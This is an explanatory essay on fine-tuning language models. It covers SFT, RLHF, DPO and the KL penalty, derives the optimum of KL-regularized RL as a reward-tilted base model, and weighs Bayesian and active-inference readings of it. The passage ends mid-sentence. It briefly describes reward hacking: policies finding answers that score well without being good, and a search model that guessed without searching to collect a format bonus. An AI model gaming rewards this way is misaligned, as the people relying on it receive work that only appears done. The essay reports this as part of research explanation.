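# Fine-tuning and KL-regularized reinforcement learning as giving a predictor prior preferences

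## Predictors, preference tuning and the ideas needed to compare them

A large language model begins as a predictor, a system trained only to assign accurate probabilities to what comes next in a text. Few users encounter a model in this state, because before release developers tune it on examples of good answers, on people's choices between rival answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. Given the line "My tomato plants have yellow leaves, what should I do?", an untuned model may well continue with a second gardener's complaint or a forum signature, because text like that often follows such a line. The tuned model instead gives advice about watering and nitrogen.

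There are at least two ways to describe this change. The tuning may have given the model a goal, a helpful answer, and the model now produces text to reach it. Or the model may still be predicting, and the tuning only changed which text it expects after a question, to the kind that people rate highly. Bayesian statistics and a theory of the brain called active inference are both relevant because both can express a goal as a probability distribution. Comparing the two descriptions requires a step-by-step account of what the tuning does and a small amount of probability theory.

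### How a predictor becomes an assistant

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mathematically it is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens: every possible text x has a probability π(x), and these probabilities sum to one. Nobody could list them all, so the model supplies them one token at a time:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The vertical bar means "given". If the model gives "turning" a probability of 0.2 after "the leaves are", and "yellow" a probability of 0.5 after "the leaves are turning", the two-word continuation has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

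Pretraining sets the model's probabilities by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it that training can change) so that, at each position in a very large body of text, the token that came next becomes more probable. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, as the negative log-likelihood of the text, which is the sum of −log π over its tokens. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the text. The loss does not reward usefulness to a reader. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later stages of training, explains that such a model continues the user's text rather than answering it.

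Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but changes the training text. Developers collect demonstrations, each an instruction with a good response, and train the model to predict the responses. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full SFT recipe for an open model with 106 billion parameters. It uses about nine million demonstrations, and only 27.0 billion of their 44.5 billion tokens count toward the loss, which excludes user messages, system instructions and tool output. The model sees those parts as context but is not trained to produce them. After SFT it is still a predictor, but one specialized in the assistant's side of the conversation.

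Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, usually another neural network, which gives each answer a score r such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. The human data are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

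In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The original recipe, which *Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes for engineers, uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). Chang and colleagues use a later method, GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. When they trained their model to search the web, they sampled 16 answers per question and subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the question has no effect on the weights. They had first tested the model eight times on each candidate question and dropped the 31.4% it always solved and the 15.5% it never solved. This kind of training can make good answers common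 only if the model already produces them at least occasionally.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model is now a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, with tokens as the actions. Many versions of RLHF do not maximize reward alone. They maximize

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of the texts that the policy π writes. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π0, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, and β sets its weight. The name "base model" strictly belongs to the raw product of pretraining, but in this formula it covers whichever copy serves as the reference, and that copy has often been through SFT already. Korbak and colleagues give a reason for the penalty that would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Without it, the best possible policy would put all its probability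 on the highest-scoring text and never write anything else. Reward models are also far from perfect, and a policy under strong pressure tends to find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an alternative to RLHF that takes less compute. It trains the model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgement with a check of whether the mathematical answer matches or the code passes its tests. This makes the reward harder to exploit, but exploitation is still possible. For example, Chang and colleagues gave their search model a small bonus for putting its final answer in the right format, then removed it after the model began to collect the bonus by guessing without searching.

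Developers in 2026 use most of these methods together. Chang and colleagues ran SFT, then six stages of reinforcement learning with rewards from checking programs or language-model judges, and put RLHF last because its learned reward is the easiest to exploit. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it still hires workers for "preference selection". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. For an older system, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data. These descriptions are too general to show how large a KL penalty each company applies, if any, which matters for any theory that depends on the penalty.

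### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and the logarithm is the natural one. In other words, it is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with P supplying the weights. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

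Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, Yes and No. The base model gives each of them 0.5, and the tuned model gives Yes 0.9 and No 0.1. Then

KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368

KL(base ‖ tuned) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

The two numbers differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order of its arguments matters. If the tuned model always answers Yes, the first quantity rises only to 0.693, while the second becomes infinite, because the tuned model now gives zero probability to an answer that the base model gives half the time. The RLHF penalty puts the tuned model first, so it is moderate when the tuned model stops writing things the base model would have written, and very large when the tuned model writes things to which the base model assigns almost no probability. Pretraining and SFT use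 the opposite order. As Korbak and colleagues point out, supervised training minimizes the divergence from the data to the model, which is increased greatly by every kind of text in the data that the model fails to cover.

The same example shows what β does. Let Yes earn a reward of 1 and No a reward of 0, and compute the objective J for a few possible tuned models:

| Tuned model (Yes/No) | Expected reward | KL(tuned ‖ base) | J with β = 1 | J with β = 0.1 |
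|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 70/30 | 0.70 | 0.082 | 0.618 | 0.692 |
| 90/10 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.532 | 0.863 |
| 100/0 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.931 |

With β = 1, the 70/30 model is the best of the four, and a model that always says Yes does worse than one that never changed. With β = 0.1, the reward dominates, and the model that always says Yes moves from last place to first. In practice, β can be much smaller. Chang and colleagues used 0.001 when they trained their search model, with the model at the start of that stage as the reference. Rewards went up to 1, so a divergence of 100 would have subtracted a tenth of the top reward. Even this weak penalty had a visible effect. The model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty and only to 0.94 with it. In this run, the penalty limited a drift toward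 more random output, the opposite of the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

### Bayes' rule and variational inference

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h once someone has observed o:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) · P(h) / P(o)

The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. The likelihood, P(o | h), is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(h | o), is the probability of the hypothesis given the observation. Suppose 10% of the people who comment on a health forum are doctors, and the word "tachycardia" appears in 20% of doctors' comments and 1% of everyone else's. If a comment contains the word, the posterior probability that a doctor wrote it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or about 69%. A model that predicts the rest of such a comment well has to shift its probabilities in much the same way.

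The difficulty lies in the denominator. P(o) is a sum over every hypothesis, which is easy with two kinds of commenter and hopeless when the hypotheses are all the texts a model could write. Variational inference gets around this by approximation. One picks a family of manageable distributions q and looks for the member with the smallest KL(q ‖ P(h | o)). It may seem that this requires knowing the posterior already, but the divergence splits into two parts:

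KL(q ‖ P(h | o)) = F(q) + log P(o), where F(q) = E[log q(h) − log P(h, o)]

The average in F runs over hypotheses drawn from q, and P(h, o) is the likelihood times the prior, so F needs no sum over all hypotheses. The other part, log P(o), does not depend on q, so any change to q that lowers F lowers the divergence by the same amount. Statisticians call F the variational free energy, and machine learning researchers usually work with its negative, the evidence lower bound. In the forum example, a guess that assigns probability 0.5 to the writer being a doctor gives F = 3.62. The exact posterior gives 3.54, which equals −log P(o) and is the minimum over all q. The gap of 0.08 is the KL divergence between the guess and the posterior. If the family of distributions does not contain the posterior, some gap remains however long the search runs.

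### Active inference and the two readings

Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses free energy to explain both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between the observations an agent expects and those it gets. In the version set out in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), an agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability model of hidden causes and the observations they produce. Perception lowers the variational free energy, F, by changing the agent's beliefs about the causes, as when someone feels warmth and infers a heat source nearby. Action changes the observations instead, as when someone who expects to be warm feels cold and shuts the window. The agent scores possible plans by their expected free energy, and the theory represents what the agent wants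 by making preferred sensations more probable in the agent's own model. In this theory, a "belief" is any probability distribution over a variable, and the "surprise" of an observation is −log P(o), which the agent need not consciously feel. F is an upper bound on this surprise.

Preference tuning can be interpreted in two ways. Korbak and colleagues proposed a Bayesian interpretation, in which the base model is the prior, the reward is evidence, and tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference toward the posterior. The posterior is the base model reweighted in favour of high-reward text. In the active inference interpretation, tuning gives the predictor prior preferences, so that it assigns high probability to the outcomes people want and brings them about by acting on its predictions.

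## The optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a reweighted base model

The Bayesian interpretation of preference tuning rests on a short piece of algebra. Tuning with a KL penalty maximizes

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ π0)

where q is any candidate model and E_q is an average over texts drawn from it. Of all possible distributions over texts, exactly one maximizes J. To obtain it, multiply the base model's probability for each text by exp(r(x)/β), then rescale the results so that they sum to one. This is the tilted distribution, the posterior of the Bayesian interpretation.

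### The derivation

The KL divergence is an average log ratio, so both terms of J are averages over the same texts:

J(q) = E_q[r(x) − β log q(x) + β log π0(x)]

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(q) = −β · E_q[log(q(x) / (π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)))]

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it:

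Z = Σ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

p(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The denominator is now Z · p(x). Since Z is the same for every text, log Z comes out of the average:

J(q) = β · [log Z − KL(q ‖ p)]

Z does not depend on q, so the only way to raise J is to reduce KL(q ‖ p). This divergence is zero only when q equals p, so p is the unique optimum, with J = β log Z. The rewards need an upper limit because Z could otherwise be infinite. If q is restricted, for example to the distributions that one neural network can represent, the best choice is still the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ p), even if that divergence is far from zero.

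For any two texts x and y, the tilted distribution satisfies

p(x) / p(y) = π0(x) / π0(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

Adding a constant to every reward therefore does not change the optimum. Neither does doubling both the rewards and β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known. If the base model gives a text zero probability, the optimum does too, however high the text's reward.

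### Why the objective is an evidence lower bound

To read p as a posterior, one needs an event on which to condition. Korbak and colleagues use an optimality variable O, an invented yes-or-no event meaning "this text was optimal", whose probability rises with the reward:

P(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β)

A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If any reward is positive, subtracting the highest reward from all of them fixes this without changing p. With π0 as the prior, the total probability that O = 1 is Σ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which is Z, so Bayes' rule gives P(x | O = 1) = p(x).

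The variational free energy for this problem, with texts as the hypotheses and O = 1 as the observation, is

F(q) = E_q[log q(x) − log π0(x) − r(x)/β] = −J(q)/β

Maximizing J is thus the same as minimizing free energy, and J/β is the evidence lower bound. The evidence is Z, the probability of the observation, and J/β equals log Z minus KL(q ‖ p).

The invented event has a plain meaning in a case that Korbak and colleagues consider, where the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1. Then exp(r(x)) is the probability that x is inoffensive, Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive, and p is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A score fitted to human choices has no such ready-made meaning, but the same algebra applies whether or not the score counts as evidence.

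### An example with three answers

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the answer with the highest reward is also the least likely. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. These products sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing each one by Z gives the tilted distribution.

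| Model | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Reward alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

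At β = 1 the most probable answer is B, which has neither the highest reward nor the highest base probability. At β = 0.5 the reward counts twice as much, and C becomes the most probable answer. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always answers C.

The penalty prevents this collapse by changing what each answer is worth. It amounts to replacing r(x) with an adjusted reward:

r(x) + β log π0(x) − β log q(x)

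An answer's adjusted reward falls as the model gives it more probability. Korbak points out in his thesis that this is not a standard reinforcement learning reward, because it depends on the policy being trained. At the optimum, every answer has the same adjusted reward, β log Z. In the example with β = 1, A has 0 + log(0.6/0.28), B has 1 + log(0.3/0.38) and C has 2 + log(0.1/0.34), and with unrounded probabilities each comes to 0.77. Moving probability between answers then brings no gain, so the model keeps writing all three.

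A language model does not pick whole answers, however. It picks tokens, and the tilted distribution determines their probabilities too:

p(next token | text so far) = π0(next token | text so far) · V(text with the token) / V(text so far)

Here V is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the base model's possible completions of the text. Suppose that B and C both begin with "Water" and A does not. The base model gives "Water" a probability of 0.4. At β = 1, V is 3.89 after that word and 2.15 before it, so the tuned probability is 0.4 × 3.89 / 2.15 = 0.72, which equals the sum of the new probabilities of B and C. At the exact optimum, a word's probability therefore depends on the answers that could follow it, and a network that matches this optimum has to anticipate those answers in some form. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* derives the same rule for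 an agent that moves between states. There, the probability of each action is its default probability times an exponential of the value of the next state, divided by a normalizing constant.

### Yes-or-no rewards and literal conditioning

Many tasks give a reward of 1 to an answer that passes a check and 0 to one that fails. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the failing ones unchanged before rescaling, so passing answers keep their relative probabilities. If one correct proof was three times as probable as another in the base model, it is still three times as probable at the optimum.

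As β falls towards zero, the factor grows without limit and the failing answers lose all their probability. The tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing the check:

p(x) → π0(x | x passes) = π0(x) / A₁ if x passes, and 0 if it fails

where A₁ is the base model's pass rate. No invented event is needed here, because the check itself supplies the event. The limit also settles a question that the reward alone leaves open. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many distributions have a perfect expected reward. A model that repeats one correct answer forever scores 1, and so does one that spreads its probability over all of them. Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie, and of all the distributions that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. Some recent training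 methods drop the penalty, as Dymetman notes, and for them the equations do not single out any of these distributions.

Dymetman also gives a formula that turns β into a more understandable quantity, the pass rate μ of the optimum:

1/β = log(μ / (1 − μ)) + log((1 − A₁) / A₁)

For a target of 90%, a base model that passes 10% of the time needs β ≈ 0.23, and one that passes half the time needs β ≈ 0.45. A base model that already passes 90% of the time needs no tilt, which corresponds to an infinite β. The same β can therefore lead to very different pass rates for different base models. The formula is Bayes' rule in log-odds form, where the posterior log odds of passing equal the prior log odds plus 1/β. With a yes-or-no reward, the weight of 0.001 that Chang and colleagues used for their search model would multiply the odds by exp(1000), so the theoretical optimum would be almost identical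 to the filtered model.

Dymetman proves that KL(filtered ‖ p) shrinks to zero as β falls, but KL(p ‖ filtered) is infinite at every positive β, because p gives failing answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives every text some probability, so its divergence from the filtered model, in the order that reinforcement learning uses, is always infinite. Training therefore cannot target the filtered model directly by minimizing that divergence. Training can target it indirectly with a very small β, but in a toy model that Dymetman could compute exactly, this collapsed onto a single valid answer.

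### From control theory to language models

The mathematics comes from control theory. In 2007 Emanuel Todorov described a class of problems in which a controller directly chooses the probabilities of a system's next state. The objective penalizes being in undesirable states, and it also penalizes the KL divergence of the chosen probabilities from the system's passive dynamics, which describe how the system would move if left alone. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains why the second penalty is necessary. Without it, the best choice would be to jump to the lowest-penalty state with certainty, the same collapse that pure reward maximization causes in a language model.

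Hilbert Kappen had obtained a related solution in 2005 for systems that move continuously under random noise. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, then wrote the entire control cost as one KL divergence. The optimal distribution over a system's future paths is its passive dynamics multiplied by exp(−cost) and divided by a normalizing constant Z, and the lowest achievable cost is −log Z. With cost as negative reward and β = 1, this is the language model result. In one example, four blocks are stacked in a tower on a ring of four positions, and the passive dynamics shift blocks at random to neighbouring positions. The task is to move the tower to the opposite position in eight steps. Kappen and colleagues fixed the starting and final states and calculated the probabilities of the moves in between, so the plan is the random block-moving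 conditioned on the required final state. The first block goes left or right with equal probability, because both routes are equally long. Taking the most probable move at each step, with ties broken at random, spreads the blocks over all four positions and then rebuilds the tower in the right place.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to a pretrained sequence model. They trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the "prior policy", and tuned a second copy with rewards for following rules of music theory. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL(q ‖ p), where p is the frozen network and c corresponds to β. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far from the frozen copy that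 the copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as random choice among the 38 options.

A second experiment by Jaques and colleagues, on molecules written as strings of characters, shows the effect of the prior more directly. The tuned network scored higher on most of the chemical measures in its reward, but it tended to produce simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Simple strings are more likely to be valid and to score well on some of these measures, and carbon was already common in the original network's output. The reward and prior together favoured these molecules even though the molecules scored worse on a measure of resemblance to drugs.

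Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the objective to human feedback, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The KL penalty kept the output varied and close to text on which the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, it also helped define the goal, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the base model's outputs and used β = 0.1 for one summarization task. At the exact optimum, a reward advantage of one standard deviation would multiply a summary's probability relative to another's by exp(10), or about 22,000. With β this small, the base model has little influence on which of two summaries is more probable unless their rewards are nearly equal.

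Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for the optimum without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) and concluded that KL-regularized reinforcement learning is also a way of matching a target distribution. In the same year, Korbak, Perez and Buckley added the Bayesian interpretation.

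### Separating the target from the method

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating tuning into modelling, which means choosing the target distribution p, and inference, which means finding a way to sample from it. Tuning can fail because the reward does not capture what people want, even if the model matches p exactly, or because training does not reach p, even if p was chosen well.

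Rejection sampling, like reinforcement learning, is a method of inference, but it leaves the base model's weights unchanged. For a yes-or-no check, a program draws answers from the base model and discards those that fail. The remaining answers have exactly the filtered model's distribution. If 10% of the base model's answers pass, this takes ten draws per accepted answer on average. For graded rewards, the program keeps an answer with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-answer example with β = 1, it always keeps C, keeps B 37% of the time and A 14% of the time, and needs about 3.4 draws per accepted answer. When good answers are very rare, the method needs too many draws to be practical. Ziegler and colleagues used a related technique, reweighting many samples from the base model, to estimate how much reward the exact optimum would earn,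 but they could do this only for small divergences. After two million training samples, their trained models earned clearly less reward than the estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

An ideally tuned network thus produces the same distribution of answers as an untuned one with a filter attached. Anyone who argues that tuning gives a model a goal has to base the claim on something other than that distribution, such as what happens inside the network, or accept that the untuned model and its filter together also have the goal.

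Korbak and colleagues illustrate modelling with a chatbot that must never swear. The target distribution is π0(x) · b(x) / Z, where b(x) is 1 if the text contains no curse word and 0 if it does. Their paper and Korbak's thesis both swap these two values, which would make the chatbot swear in every text. But they explain that texts with curse words get zero probability, so they clearly intended the definition given here.

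*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced this construction, calling the method generation with distributional control. The user sets conditions that must hold either for every text ("mentions Paris") or for the output as a whole ("half of the biographies are about women"). Among the distributions that meet these conditions, the target is the one closest to the base model. If the conditions apply to every text, the target is the base model restricted to texts that meet them. If they apply to the output as a whole, the target is the base model multiplied by an exponential of weighted features, which is again a tilted distribution.

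Training then minimizes KL(target ‖ q), the opposite order from reinforcement learning. As in pretraining, this order pushes the model to cover everything in the target. The divergence is an average over texts from the target, which nobody can sample directly. Khalifa and colleagues instead sample texts from a stand-in model, at first the base model, and weight each text by the ratio of its target score to its probability under the stand-in. The larger the weight, the more strongly training raises the text's probability. When the trained model gets closer to the target than the stand-in is, it replaces the stand-in.

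Khalifa and colleagues tested distributional control on GPT-2 with 17 conditions on individual texts, including single words, word lists and sentiment classifiers. Training on the reward alone met the conditions quickly, but the output became repetitive and moved very far from GPT-2. The KL-penalized method of Ziegler and colleagues got slightly more reward than distributional control, but its text was less varied and its training less stable. Distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2 and to the target, though some of its texts still failed the conditions when training stopped. In a separate test, it raised the share of women in generated biographies from 7.4% to about 36%, against a target of 50%.

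If training maximizes reward alone, no reward for individual biographies can produce an even split, because the optimum would be all women or all men, or every split would be equally good. A KL penalty makes an even split possible. By Dymetman's formula, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β ≈ 0.40, has an optimum with exactly half women, which is the distribution Khalifa and colleagues were aiming for. In this case the two methods differ only in their inference.

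Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such comparisons. They credit the success of RLHF to the divergence term and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for tuning language models, because reinforcement learning degenerates without a divergence term, while minimizing a divergence works well without reinforcement learning. One objection is that collapse onto a single output might be harmless, since someone who asks for a translation wants only the best one. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution also indicates how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

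The experiments of Khalifa and colleagues only partly support this argument, because a KL penalty did not always prevent collapse. When the condition was very positive sentiment, two sentences made up about 80% of 10,000 samples from the KL-penalized model. The more common one was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The exact optimum would have kept the positive texts in the same proportions as in GPT-2, so the collapse was a failure of inference rather than a flaw in the target distribution.

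## Whether a reward can count as evidence

The optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the form of a Bayesian posterior. This shows that tuning is a way of learning from evidence only if exp(r(x)/β) is a likelihood, β gives the evidence its proper weight, and the form rules out some possible results of tuning. All three assumptions are open to doubt, and other explanations of the KL penalty lead to the same formula.

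### An event that nobody observes

Someone who reads the word "tachycardia" in a forum comment learns something about its author, but tuning involves no comparable observation. Korbak and colleagues say the evidence is the assumption that the tuned model is optimal for the reward, and they represent this assumption with the optimality variable O. The variable comes from control as inference, a method that treats choosing actions as a probability problem. In a 2018 tutorial on the method, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Sergey Levine attaches an optimality variable to every step of a task and makes the probability that it equals 1 the exponential of that step's reward. He then assumes, without checking, that all the variables equal 1 and asks which actions are probable.

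Calculating a probability under a supposition is legitimate. A forecaster can work out the chance of rain if the wind turns west without knowing whether it will. But the usual reason for adopting a posterior as one's new opinion is that the event it conditions on has happened, and in fine-tuning on a reward, no such event has happened.

In the three-answer example, where A, B and C earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the posterior probability of C at β = 1 is 0.34. This is the probability that an answer is C, given that the base model wrote it and an imaginary judge, whose probability of approval is proportional to exp(r), approved it. It is not the probability that C is the best answer, which is 1 because the rewards are known and C's is the highest.

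Some rewards do refer to a real event. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, people can check the claim by counting how many of the texts with a score of log 0.8 are in fact inoffensive. A reward model fitted to human comparisons also predicts a real event, namely that a rater prefers one answer to another, but its probability is not exp(r). Suppose that a rater compares each answer with a copy of B. By the formula that defines the reward model, A wins 27% of the time, B 50% and C 73%. Conditioning the base model on a win gives a different result from the tilted distribution:

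| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Base model, given that a rater prefers the answer to B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Tilted distribution at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The two posteriors nearly agree only if the rival answer is far better than anything the model writes, because the chance of winning is then almost proportional to exp(r). With an ordinary rival, exp(r) overstates how much a high score raises the chance that the rater picks the model's answer.

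### The designer decides how strong the evidence is

Halving β squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent judge had given the same text the same score. Chang and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for their search model, which is equivalent to a thousand such judgements at β = 1. A thousand independent judgements would justify that much confidence because their errors tend to cancel, but repeating one reward model's score a thousand times repeats the same error.

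When the reward is a calibrated log probability, the correct value of β is 1. For other rewards, developers choose β by its effects. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose a target for the KL divergence from the base model and let a feedback controller adjust β during training. If the divergence is at least 20% above the target, the controller raises β by 2% per update, so a hundred such updates in a row make β about seven times as large. In Bayesian terms, this means deciding how far an opinion should move and then adjusting the strength of the evidence until it moves that far.

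Other developers remove the penalty. The lecture shows a training run of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern the lecture describes as healthy. Without the penalty, the run has no tilted distribution as its target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on settings such as β.

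### Any change fits the formula

The triviality objection is that Bayes' form excludes almost nothing. Let q be any tuned model that gives positive probability to the same texts as the base model, and define a reward as

r(x) = β · log(q(x) / π0(x))

If r(x) = β log(q(x)/π0(x)), then π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) equals q(x), so q is the exact optimum for this reward, however q was produced. A programming error that made a model end every answer with a limerick would also produce a "posterior", for a reward that favours limericks. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO uses the same identity to treat the log ratio of the two models as an implicit reward.

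Decision theory allows a similar freedom. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, describe how changes in probabilities can offset changes in rewards, leaving choices the same. One version, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 + u, where u is its utility, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and divides the utility by 1 + u. Suppose a gamble pays a utility of 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 1.5. The gamble has an expected utility of 2, so it is better. After the change, it pays 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.75 with probability 2/3, for an expected utility of 0.67, while the alternative is worth 0.6. The gamble is still better, and the ranking of any two options stays the same as long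 as 1 + u is positive. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether someone thinks a good outcome is likely or values it highly.

The Bayesian claim is testable if someone fixes the reward and β before training and the training then reaches its target. A researcher can compute the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to many answers to one prompt, then plot the change in each answer's log probability against its reward. The points should lie on a straight line with a slope of 1/β. If longer answers gained more probability than their rewards justify, the points would scatter off the line, and the tuned model would not be the posterior for that reward.

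A second test is whether the order of training stages matters. Bayesian updates commute, so learning two facts in either order leads to the same opinion. The order of tuning stages wouldn't matter either if every stage reached its optimum, used the previous stage's model as its reference and had a fixed reward, because the exponentiated rewards would multiply. Yet Chang and colleagues deliberately put RLHF last, which makes sense only if real training departs from exact conditioning.

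### Updating without a likelihood

One reply is that rational updating does not require a likelihood. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2016), the statisticians Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker replaced it with a loss, a number that measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data:

new belief ∝ prior · exp(−w · loss)

Suppose someone wants to estimate the median income in a town but has no model of how incomes are distributed. The loss for a candidate median can be the sum of its distances from the observed incomes, and the formula turns this loss into a distribution over candidates. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker justify the exponential by requiring coherence, which means that processing the data in two batches must give the same result as processing them all at once. The new belief also minimizes the expected loss, weighted by w, plus the KL divergence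 from the prior. This is the objective of preference tuning, with the loss as negative reward and w as 1/β.

This shows that a posterior need not come from a model of how the evidence arose, but it supports the Bayesian reading of tuning less than it seems to. In the income example, there is an unknown fact, and each new income adds to the loss, so the belief narrows as data accumulate. In tuning, the data are people's choices, which are used to train the reward model. The reward function is then fixed while the language model is tuned, so lowering β narrows the distribution without any new facts about the texts.

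Minimum-KL updating, the principle behind Khalifa and colleagues' distributional control, offers another reply. It selects the distribution closest to the prior among those that meet a requirement, such as "the expected reward must be 1.06". In the three-answer example, this requirement gives β = 1, so β no longer has to represent the strength of anything. But the rule works equally well whether the requirement states a fact or a wish. Khalifa and colleagues required half of the biographies to be about women because they wanted that proportion, not because they had discovered it.

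Even if one accepts the inference, its standard version ignores the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, and with it the value of finding out, as Brendan O'Donoghue, Ian Osband and Catalin Ionescu pointed out in 2020 in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. Suppose that one answer is known to earn 1, and a new kind of answer will always earn either 2 or −2, with equal probability. If a thousand similar questions will follow, trying the new kind once is clearly worthwhile. But with equal base probabilities and β = 0.1, taking the exponential of the expected rewards makes the new answer about 22,000 times less likely than the familiar one, exactly as if the new answer were known to earn 0.

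### Other explanations of the penalty

Many reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far a policy can move in one update, because the samples that guide the update come from the old policy and become misleading as the new one departs from it. PPO does this by design. A KL penalty could serve the same purpose, but the result depends on which policy it refers to. If the reference is always the policy from the previous step, then each step multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k steps, the policy is proportional to

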